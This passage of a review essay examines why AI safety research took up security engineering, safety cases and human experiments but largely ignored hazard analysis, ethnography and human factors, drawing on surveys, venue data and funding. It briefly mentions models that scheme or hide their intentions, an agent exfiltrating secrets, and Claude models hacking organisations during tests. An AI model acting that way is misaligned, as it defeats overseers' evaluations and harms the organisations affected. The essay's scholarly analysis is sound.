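The review covers papers up to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so its findings apply more to AI research in general than to safety testing. Reviewers who read the same paper also agreed only moderately on how to classify it. Still, the outside engineers who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had in effect questioned the construct validity of a frontier company's tests by doubting that they measured the skills that matter in real use.

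### Why researchers who value human studies seldom run them

Testing a measure often means collecting data from people, and Bo and colleagues investigated why AI safety and ethics researchers do this so rarely. They surveyed 32 technical researchers, 25 who worked on governance, 10 who worked on philosophy or ethics, and 26 "sociotechnical" researchers from fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction. All four groups valued research with people more than they practised it. They particularly wanted to do more studies in real settings rather than in laboratories.

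The survey then described four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, respondents rated the usefulness of methods that involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and methods that did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Technical researchers favoured the human methods about a third of a point less than sociotechnical researchers did on a five-point scale. They also collaborated least across disciplines.

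The preference for methods involving people was weaker for minor or future risks. That's partly reasonable, since researchers can't do fieldwork on events that haven't happened, such as human extinction.

Respondents said practical obstacles had kept them from doing such research more than doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust. They rated lack of time highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. They rated the doubts at only 1.2.

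One interviewee had abandoned a fully planned $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 a paper. Bo and colleagues compare the two figures, but the contrast is extreme because neuroscience is expensive. An online experiment like Carro's presumably costs far less. Time is also a deterrent. The second interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and just wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result "and then it's done".

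Some of the pressure against studying people is social. Several junior researchers had supervisors or institutions that saw little value in it. One woman in a theoretical group avoided it because she feared colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research".

The interviewees also had doubts about the research itself:

- A policy manager called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled".
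- A philosopher questioned how studies define and measure "trust in AI", which is a worry about construct validity again, this time in research on people.
- An industry researcher pointed out that companies update their models too often to test every version with human participants.
- Another interviewee thought simulation might be a more practical way to study effects on whole populations.

These are good reasons to be selective about human studies, though the first two call for better studies more than for fewer.

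The sample is clearly limited. It came mostly from one conference, more than 90% of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry. The interviewees volunteered, and most already had some experience of research with people. The researchers behind the survey all do such research themselves.

Bo and colleagues reason that the real divide between disciplines is wider than the one they measured, because sceptics probably stayed away. That may be so, but the sceptics' absence would also make agreement that human studies are valuable look broader than it is.

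### What entered and what stayed out

AI safety researchers have most readily adopted randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the thing being tested. In an uplift study, researchers might ask 100 biology students to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. All of them can use the internet, and a randomly chosen half can also use an AI model. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which students had the model. If the students without the model average 40 points and those with it average 55, the model's uplift is 15 points. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute this difference to the model if it is too large to be due to luck.

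Two of Bo's interviewees described uplift studies as a favourite design. These studies suit the field well because they produce a number and address a question companies already ask, whether a model would help someone do serious harm. Their weakness is realism, since a student who spends an afternoon on a task with no bad intentions is a poor substitute for an attacker who has a year. The people who run these trials acknowledge this weakness, but according to Bo and colleagues, they rarely draw on the social science that has dealt with it.

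AI safety has also taken up experiments on persuasion and reliance. Cheng and colleagues (2026), cited by Bo and colleagues, found that AI that flatters people makes them less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. Rathje and colleagues found that such AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *Confirmation bias* (2025) let participants check a model's long answers online and gave half of the participants research guidance from the same model. It concluded that meaningfully helping human judges is not simple when they know the AI is usually, but not always, right.

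Until very recently, according to Bo and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated on what models can do and paid less attention to how people use them. OpenAI has since studied emotional use of ChatGPT, and a 2026 paper from Anthropic examined how AI affects the learning of skills. Anthropic also has a societal impacts team, and its test of Claude Code's permission prompts was effectively a human experiment. The policy manager in Bo's study warned that companies have a business interest in making their models look robust, and that people trust the companies' findings too easily because the companies employ famous scientists.

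Experiments on people have gained a foothold, since researchers run them regularly and a government institute employs specialists in them. Construct validity is less established. Researchers have used the concept to criticise benchmarks, but nearly half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with no evidence of construct validity.

Other parts of social science have hardly entered AI safety. Ethnographers spend months watching how people live or work. Organisational sociologists study how a company's routines and incentives shape its decisions, including those that lead to disasters. In participatory research, the people affected by a technology help decide what to study. Qualitative and participatory methods are fairly common in research on AI ethics, but that work has developed largely apart from AI safety. In its broad call for cognitive science, the British institute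 asks mainly for experiments.

Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss objected to this kind of selection in 2019, a few months after Irving and Askell's paper. They argued that AI developers need the whole range of social science, including qualitative disciplines. Their case is strongest where nobody yet knows what the harm is, because an experiment can measure only the outcomes its designers thought to include.

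Qualitative work can also be done badly. Sloane, Moss and others later warned that developers might consult people just for show. Bo and colleagues fear that experiments could also be done for show, which they call "human-washing".

Two of Bo's technical interviewees argued the opposite, that policy should rest on measured effects, ideally from large experiments. They have a point, because a regulator deciding whether to restrict a feature needs to know how many people it harms and how badly, and ten interviews can't show that. A sociotechnical researcher in the same study answered this sort of objection by saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good.

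Both are right about different stages of the work. Suppose regulators worry that chatbots make people lonely. Researchers might interview ten heavy users and learn that these users don't feel lonely but have stopped phoning their friends. They could then count phone calls in a large trial. If the trial only measured how lonely people felt, they might miss this change and conclude, with high statistical confidence, that nothing was wrong.

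## How the field defined its problem

AI safety researchers rarely use ethnography or hazard analysis, two methods that otherwise have little in common. Perhaps both methods answer questions that these researchers were not asking. This explanation can be called conceptual fit: people in a field take up an outside method when it answers a question they are already asking.

Conceptual fit explains nothing if the only evidence of the field's question is the methods it uses, because then every method in use fits by definition. Texts written before most of the borrowing are better evidence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked what a very capable machine would pursue, and Amodei and colleagues asked how a learning algorithm could come to behave in ways nobody intended. Roughly, the field wanted to know what a model might do and whether it would do something harmful that nobody wanted. If conceptual fit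 is the right explanation, the field should adopt methods that answer this question, whichever discipline they come from, and not adopt others, even if engineers elsewhere respect them. Exceptions of either kind would count against the explanation.

### Object, cause and result

The field has mostly studied models, not the settings where people use them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. This focus on models fits the weak uptake of human factors, whose specialists need a person with a task to study, but not the strong uptake of security for model weights, which concerns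 a company's staff, buildings and networks.

The field also tends to imagine harm as coming from a capable agent with its own goals. Carlucci and colleagues point out that most existing frameworks for loss of control trace it to deception, scheming or drifting behaviour by the model. System safety engineers, by contrast, expect many accidents to come from interactions among parts that each work properly. Security engineers already imagine an opponent who plans, and they can put a model in the opponent's place without changing much else. That may be why the field adopted their methods so easily.

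Then there is the kind of result a method produces. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. A pass rate makes it easy to rank models, but it can mislead about risk. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

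estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real chats, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 involved hate or toxicity. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of test requests the model did not refuse gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity, a much larger difference than the one between the refusal rates.

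STPA produces a list of scenarios for one system rather than a score, so researchers can't easily use it to rank models. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly produce a different list. They regard this as normal for a qualitative method, since other people can check the judgements behind it.

### Contrasts within a discipline

Comparing security engineering with human factors is a weak test of conceptual fit. Security engineers have more prestige among computer scientists and share much of their training, and either advantage could explain their success. Comparing two methods from the same discipline is a better test because their prestige and training are roughly equal.

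| Method | What it mainly studies | Where it looks for harm | What it produces | Uptake in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case, as AI companies write it | A finished model | The model's goals, or people misusing it | A judgement about one model | Foothold |
| STPA | A model together with its users and owner | Interactions among the parts | Scenarios for one setting | No foothold |
| Attack testing | A model | An attacker | A success rate | Foothold |
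| Disclosure of model flaws | A model in public use | Anything an outsider finds | A report on one flaw | Partial |
| Experiments on people | People using a model | Misuse, or a model that misleads people | A measured difference | Foothold |
| Ethnography | A workplace or community | Routines and relationships | An account of one setting | Almost none |

The assumed cause of harm best separates the methods that gained a foothold from those that did not. The object studied doesn't explain why the experiments gained one, since they need people, and the form of the result doesn't explain why safety cases did, since they produce no score. This is only weak evidence, because the table covers just six methods and filling it in took a good deal of judgement.

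Safety cases and STPA come from the same engineering tradition, but AI companies have adopted safety cases more, which supports conceptual fit as an explanation for uptake. A safety case can have almost any claim at the top, including "this model cannot scheme". But the companies also made the method fit by dropping most of the evidence that engineers would collect during development. AI safety researchers also became interested in STPA once Mylius applied it to a problem they already cared about, an agent that might smuggle out a company's secrets. The companies still don't use STPA regularly, but poor fit may not be the reason, since they can write a safety case after training, while STPA is most useful early.

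The contrast between attack testing and flaw disclosure goes against the explanation. An outsider who reports a jailbreak does the same work as a red team, for the same purpose, so both methods should have fitted equally well. Part of the difference is conceptual. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objected to bug bounty proposals that would rank an AI system's harms with scoring schemes from security, because those schemes rate vulnerabilities and don't examine the system's design. Control over the result probably matters more. A company chooses its red team and decides what to publish, but an outsider who works to a disclosure deadline can publish without the company's consent.

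Experiments and ethnography differ most clearly in the form of their results, as conceptual fit would predict. Computer scientists can also judge experiments more easily, since anyone who regularly compares models can read a randomised trial, but few have learned to assess fieldwork. An ethnographer may also need months of access to a company that has secrets to protect. Construct validity fits the conceptual-fit explanation poorly. It is highly quantitative and bears directly on whether tests of models measure what they are meant to, yet many benchmarks come with no evidence of it.

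OpenAI's debate experiments are also hard to explain by conceptual fit alone. The company itself had asked how well people judge debates, so the fit was very close, yet researchers later often replaced the human judges with models. Conceptual fit helped a method get noticed but didn't guarantee that anyone would keep using it.

### Whether advanced AI is too new for older methods

AI safety researchers also argue against using some older methods because advanced AI breaks the assumptions behind them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out much of this argument. Engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification and know most of the ways it can fail, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do.

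Past accidents are the least useful guide to catastrophic loss of control over an AI, because it has never happened and so has no accident rate. Carlucci and colleagues contrast this with cyberattacks, which analysts can divide into standard steps and study with decades of data. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control in this way, as they say, but many of the available methods don't require such a calculation. STPA, for example, doesn't require failure rates. Safety engineers had also stopped relying on failure rates for ordinary software, as Khlaaf explains. A program with a design fault fails whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, not at random like a worn part. Engineers therefore look for faults in the design, and they use stricter development methods where a failure would do more damage. Risk analysis is also possible when a technology is new. According to Khlaaf and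 West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, American nuclear researchers devised the first risk analysis frameworks for a technology that was itself new.

The missing specification is a more serious difficulty, and the safety engineers largely concede it. Khlaaf writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, is little use when nobody can write the specification. Feakins and colleagues expect it and many other quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier AI.

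Khlaaf proposes specifying the setting instead. Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. By the same reasoning, a developer would assess a language model separately for drafting a bank's letters and for summarising patients' notes.

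Like STPA, this method suits a coding agent on live servers better than a public chatbot, which would need either an endless series of assessments or a ban on most uses. AI developers can fairly say that the method doesn't suit their product. Khlaaf would reply that nobody can properly assess a product with no defined use, and that this is a reason to restrict the product. They disagree about what companies should be allowed to sell, which better engineering alone won't settle.

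Lee and colleagues add two practical problems. If a bank builds on another company's model, that company may change the model without warning, and the bank's safety case then describes a system that no longer exists. Developers also often lack a correct answer to test against, so they argue instead that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

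The last part of the case is that an AI may act strategically. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) compares the analyst's task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself". Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that harms from autonomous, agentic AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Khlaaf and West dismiss much of this concern as unverifiable speculation. Their dismissal has become harder to defend since Claude models hacked real organisations during Anthropic's tests, although faulty test environments, rather than strategy by the models, may explain those incidents.

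Opponents that plan are new to much of safety engineering, but security engineering has long dealt with employees who know the safeguards and want to defeat them. Strategic behaviour would also undermine AI safety's preferred evidence at least as much as it would undermine outside methods, because a model that hid its intentions would make its benchmark scores and red-teaming results unreliable. The possibility that a model will act strategically is therefore a better reason to add outside constraints, even if they might not hold forever, than to reject the methods for designing them.

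Together, these arguments justify leaving out failure-rate calculations and much of formal verification, but not hazard analysis of a company's own agents. They also can't explain the uneven uptake, because they apply to safety cases as much as to STPA. Lee and colleagues responded to the same difficulties by redesigning the safety case.

### The engineering already inside AI safety

Critics often write as though AI safety had excluded engineers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested a related belief, that the field is mainly about existential risk, by reviewing the field's literature. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They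 read these papers and kept 383.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train an accurate classifier when some training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", which included work on self-modifying agents and the papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on technological safety.

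The proportions depend heavily on how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched. The search term "robust" brought in many ordinary machine learning papers, though each paper also had to state a need for safe AI. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some of the field's central discussions take place. They acknowledge both limits. They also excluded papers whose contributions applied to only one application, and safety engineers do much of their work on specific applications. McDermid and Jia's study of sepsis treatment might well have been excluded for this reason. The review therefore probably underrepresents both writing on existential risk and hazard analysis.

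Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also count similar concerns as continuity between AI safety and older safety disciplines. They compare work on robustness and accuracy to reliability engineering. But Dobbe complains that AI researchers mistake reliability for safety, so even a large number of papers on noisy data would not reassure him.

The review refutes the broad claim that AI safety has excluded engineering, if "AI safety" means peer-reviewed papers presented as work on safe AI. It does not refute the narrower claim that system safety methods are rare among the companies, institutes and forums most concerned with frontier models. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later added 1,397 papers to the review's collection, mostly from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the British institute, and compared the enlarged collection with 1,770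 papers from two AI ethics conferences. AI safety researchers mainly tried to anticipate risks from what AI can do, while AI ethics researchers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

### What the field counts as its own work

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers and organisations often define AI safety more narrowly than preventing harm from AI, in one of two ways. Under the first definition, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes from future systems, so a study of biased hiring software falls outside it or at its margin. Under the second, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophers who ask whether an intelligent agent would have reason to seek power.

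Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both definitions and would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. The catastrophic definition separates problems that have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the contents of its training data. Definitions also influence which experts governments consult and which projects get money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

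They selected the definitions and mission statements they use as evidence, so these show that prominent people use the narrow definitions but not how many do. The evidence also shows that conceptual fit is a limited explanation, since a method can lack it either because the method is useless for preventing harm from AI or because the field has defined the harm it does prevent as someone else's subject.

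### Whether companies changed the meaning of "safety"

Khlaaf goes further, accusing AI developers of replacing the engineering meaning of "safety" with one that is easier to satisfy. Engineers distinguish what a system is supposed to do from the limits on the harm it may cause while doing it. For example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to change lanes if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. Khlaaf puts alignment in the first category because it concerns whether a system does what people want. Developers who call alignment "safety" can then treat a system as safe if it does what it was intended to do.

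Many alignment researchers would answer that human values include not endangering other drivers. Khlaaf anticipates this answer and replies that well-meant specifications still cause unforeseen harm, so someone has to look for it. She is right about that, but wrong to conclude that alignment is not part of safety at all. Feakins and colleagues, who are safety specialists themselves, regard a badly specified goal as a well-established hazard, and engineers respond to a hazard by first trying to eliminate it.

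In 2025 Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West named the practice "safety revisionism" and extended the criticism to the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming". In established industries, they argue, public institutions first decide how much risk is tolerable, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. For example, at the strictest level of one common scale, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. Google DeepMind's framework reversed the order by using a safety case to help set the limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits across companies, supports part of this criticism, reporting that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

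The historical part of the charge is weaker. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the goals of advanced AI before any of today's frontier AI companies existed, so the companies mostly inherited that concern. "Safety" is also an ordinary word that no profession owns. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without agreeing on its definition. A White House blueprint of 2022 treated discrimination as a matter of safety, while a California bill of 2024 concentrated on mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

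The term "safety case" has a settled professional meaning. Khlaaf and West focus mainly on military uses, where an official who reads the term may assume that a system has met established defence standards.

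## Where the work is published and who works with whom

A method can suit a field's problem and still go unused because nobody in the field has come across it. AI safety researchers may have taken up security engineering and neglected human factors simply because they read the same conference papers as security researchers and didn't read ergonomics journals. On this explanation, whether a discipline gains a foothold depends on whether its work appears where AI safety researchers already read and whether its practitioners become their colleagues and co-authors. A method that researchers adopted from places they didn't read would count against this explanation, as would a method they read about but didn't adopt.

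### Forums, conferences and journals

For years AI safety had no conference of its own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) mentions only workshops and panels at large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Safety papers have since become much more common in the main programmes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers made up about 0.5% of those accepted in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) and 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300).

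Much of the discussion in AI safety happens on LessWrong, a web forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. AI safety researchers also post papers on arXiv, a repository that makes them public before peer review. Researchers in the outside disciplines mostly publish elsewhere.

| Where the work appears | Main readers | What an author has to get past |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | AI safety researchers, many of them outside universities | Very little on LessWrong; the trust of existing members on the Alignment Forum |
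| arXiv | Machine learning researchers | Moderators, who may turn away texts that don't look like research |
| Machine learning conferences | Machine learning researchers | Peer review by other machine learning researchers |
| Safety-engineering workshops | Engineers of cars, aircraft and medical devices | Peer review by other engineers |
| Human-factors journals | Psychologists and ergonomists | Peer review, usually over many months |
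| Law reviews | Lawyers and legal scholars | Editors, who are often law students in the United States |

The Alignment Forum's founders chose its format deliberately. They wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but that a forum allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (EA Forum Wiki, 2022). According to Transformer, the forum's moderators don't regard a job in AI alignment as enough for membership. A newcomer can earn it by first posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but this route is poorly suited to someone like an aviation engineer with 20 years' experience.

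### The speed gap

A safety engineer who discovers a gap in a common way of supervising coding agents could describe it in a forum post that evening and get the first objections by the next morning. A preprint might take another week, mostly for the writing. A machine learning conference would add months, and an engineering journal could easily take about a year, by which time the companies may well have replaced the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

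Forums are fast, but work done there does little for an academic career. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, compared the existing venues in April 2026 and found that forums give deep expert scrutiny only to the most popular work, and that universities treat reviewing on forums as informal and seldom reward it. A human factors researcher who spends a month arguing on LessWrong therefore has little to show a promotion committee.

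Authors can also have trouble placing AI safety work in traditional journals. The journal's founders complain that these journals often lack knowledge of the alignment literature or the problems behind it. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who works on growth theory, describes trying to publish work on AI and existential risk.

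### Counting who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, rather than from outside safety disciplines. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

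A paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matches. A score of 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and is mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers, and studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

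Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Measured here as the share of collaborations that join two people from the same group, it was 83.1%. Out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were between two safety researchers, 362 were between two ethics researchers and 169 were between the two groups. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two groups.

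Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, but their detailed results count authors. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two groups. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the group labels at random, so it doesn't show that the link between the groups is especially fragile. Most networks depend on a few well-connected people, whether or not there is a divide.

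The safety and ethics groups are also not especially far apart. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, which is less than the 21.5% expected by chance but more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

The 83.1% figure needs some caution. More than half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, yet the published percentages match a count with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned the mixed authors to one side or left them out. A joint paper also pushes both authors' scores in the same direction, so co-authors will tend to look alike even if neither cared which group the other belonged to, and shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't correct for that.

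This evidence bears only indirectly on engineers, ergonomists and lawyers. None of their venues is among the twelve conferences, and the study leaves out journals and preprints, where much of the contact might take place. The study's term lists include "human-in-the-loop" and "sociotechnical perspective" as ethics terms, so a study of tired supervisors, or an STPA that used Dobbe's vocabulary, would probably have been classified as ethics work.

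Security researchers, by contrast, can publish at SaTML, one of the twelve conferences, which is about secure and trustworthy machine learning. Of its 130 papers, 112 (86%) passed the filter as safety or ethics research, compared with about 5% of ICML papers. The SaTML papers passed even though the language model was instructed to reject work on traditional cybersecurity.

Silva and Oduro give a better idea of what an outsider would find at these conferences, reporting that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Their main subject was racial harm, and 55% of the 254 papers on race appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers. Some of the separation between safety and ethics comes from their definitions, which put discrimination under ethics, but the concentration of race papers in three small venues doesn't depend on those definitions.

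### A field with its own culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety field shapes its members. They call the field an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four activities they examined: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI's progress, safety research, and prize competitions. The activities reinforce one another. A student might learn from a careers adviser which problems matter, read forecasts that make those problems seem urgent, and enter a competition to solve one of them, without needing to meet a safety engineer.

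*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes formal rules, such as requiring researchers to share their materials, so that outsiders can check the work. The study describes how the community holds together, but it can't show how often the community has turned away a useful method.

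The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. Social scientists had thus written about AI safety in a journal that AI safety researchers were unlikely to read.

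Transformer published an article in December 2025 arguing against insularity in AI safety. It describes funders and researchers who live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, and whose colleagues are often also friends or partners. In such a group, a few ideas can come to dominate without much scrutiny. The article cites a paper that compares research on scheming with the study of ape language 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the apes did.

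*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) lists three reasons that researchers outside universities and large AI companies give for not publishing in machine learning venues. They already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, presents the list as a stylised account of "a few conversations", so it is good evidence that the attitude exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

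Krueger added, more cynically, that unpublished research has a "moat" around it, because newcomers have to talk to the people who did it and nobody more skilled turns up to prove them wrong. Several people replied that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that academic formatting is tedious enough to explain why researchers don't publish, without any hidden motive.

### The case for staying small and fast

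Some researchers defend publishing on forums. A former neuroscientist answered Krueger that experts discuss journal articles in private but blog posts in public, where everyone can learn from the objections. Another researcher guessed that, for some projects, preparing results for a conference could halve the useful work that gets done. He pointed out that climate modellers also spend most of their time talking to each other, and nobody thinks that odd.

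Working with people you already trust also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that acquaintances, unlike strangers, don't have to be vetted. Saving that time is sensible if you believe that AI may transform the world within a few years, but it puts unknown engineers at a disadvantage, however good their ideas are.

Open argument works well when the people who could spot a mistake take part. Alignment researchers can find a flaw in an alignment proof within hours, but they are much less likely to notice that psychologists had already measured how attention fades by 1950. One commenter on Krueger's post warned that work can feel like progress when reviewers elsewhere would quickly recognise it as a duplicate.

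The field has also become more open since Krueger's conversations. Readers of the Transformer article called much of the criticism a few years out of date. One pointed out that the British institute had held a conference to attract academics, and claimed that most scholars from MATS, a large mentoring programme, now publish at a main conference. These are comments under an article, but they fit the growth that Silva and Oduro measured. But publishing more at machine learning conferences brings the field closer to machine learning and does little to increase its contact with ergonomics or law.

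### What the cases show about contact

Security engineering fits the explanation well. Researchers published adversarial examples, and the attacks that broke defences against them, at machine learning conferences, so AI safety researchers encountered the method in their own field's venues. But security also suited researchers who worried about scheming opponents, so this case can't separate the effect of contact from that of conceptual fit.

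Safety cases evidently gained a foothold in AI safety without shared venues, because a few people read the outside literature and explained it in the field's own terms. Engineers had written about safety cases mainly for each other until 2024, when Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues introduced the method to AI safety researchers. Anthropic soon took it up. Learning the method from publications may also be why the field adopted it incompletely. A practising safety engineer would probably have caught the mistakes that Feakins and colleagues found.

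The explanation fits hazard analysis less well. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex reported a hazard analysis to a machine learning audience, and Dobbe and Mylius posted their papers on arXiv. People in the field could read about the method, but the companies still don't appear to use it regularly. The idea of using law as a guide for AI systems had similar exposure. O'Keefe presented it on forums in 2022, but the companies have adopted little more than its vocabulary.

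Human factors shows what AI safety misses when it lacks contact with a discipline. Anthropic independently arrived at the field's way of testing attention, but not at its advice on redesigning the supervisor's job. Contact seems to matter less for whether AI safety picks up a method than for how much of the discipline's experience comes with it.

### New places to meet

The field's own meetings have begun to include some outside subjects. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), which the research non-profit FAR.AI held before NeurIPS in December 2025, brought together more than 300 researchers and included talks on safety cases, cybersecurity and governance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends two series to newcomers, this one and ILIAD, which is for mathematical approaches to alignment.

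The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has a broader scope. At its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, the economist Joseph Stiglitz disputed that markets alone would keep AI under control, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). A participant from an advocacy group, writing in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), found the discussions "focused and urgent". Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reported that the second conference, in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. It included a panel on human rights and AI governance (Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*) and a workshop on working across disciplines, run by German researchers (DFKI's *IASEAI2026 Conference*).

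Most of these accounts come from organisations describing their own part in the event, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. Roytburg and Miller also welcomed the conference but noticed that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks, mixed review panels, and events that require technical and social scientists to write together.

The Alignment Journal could have been another place for these disciplines to meet, but its editors said in the summer of 2026 that they were unlikely for now to review papers on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, governance or security engineering. They explained that the journal's topics follow their own expertise and may widen later. They also want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, which would rule out most hazard analyses of a single company's coding agent. The journal's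 founders do want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and plan to pay them, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Its advisers include Geoffrey Irving, who asked social scientists for help in 2019.

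## Who paid for the work and who was hired

The Alignment Journal plans to pay its reviewers, but $2,000 a paper isn't enough to live on. An aviation safety engineer who wants to move into AI needs a grant or a salary, and perhaps the disciplines with a foothold in AI safety are the ones whose practitioners could get one. This is hard to test because funders and employers prefer methods that already look useful, so money can accompany uptake without causing it. The most informative cases are disciplines that had money but weren't taken up, or were taken up without grants.

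### Where the grants went

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the best-known funder of AI safety. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving itself reported much more in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, with $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and bringing people into the field. Transformer may have counted only the grants that were public at the time. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

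The same post describes four AI safety grants totalling more than $300 million. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, $68 million over three. Another $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. None of the four is for safety engineering or human factors, though other grants may be.

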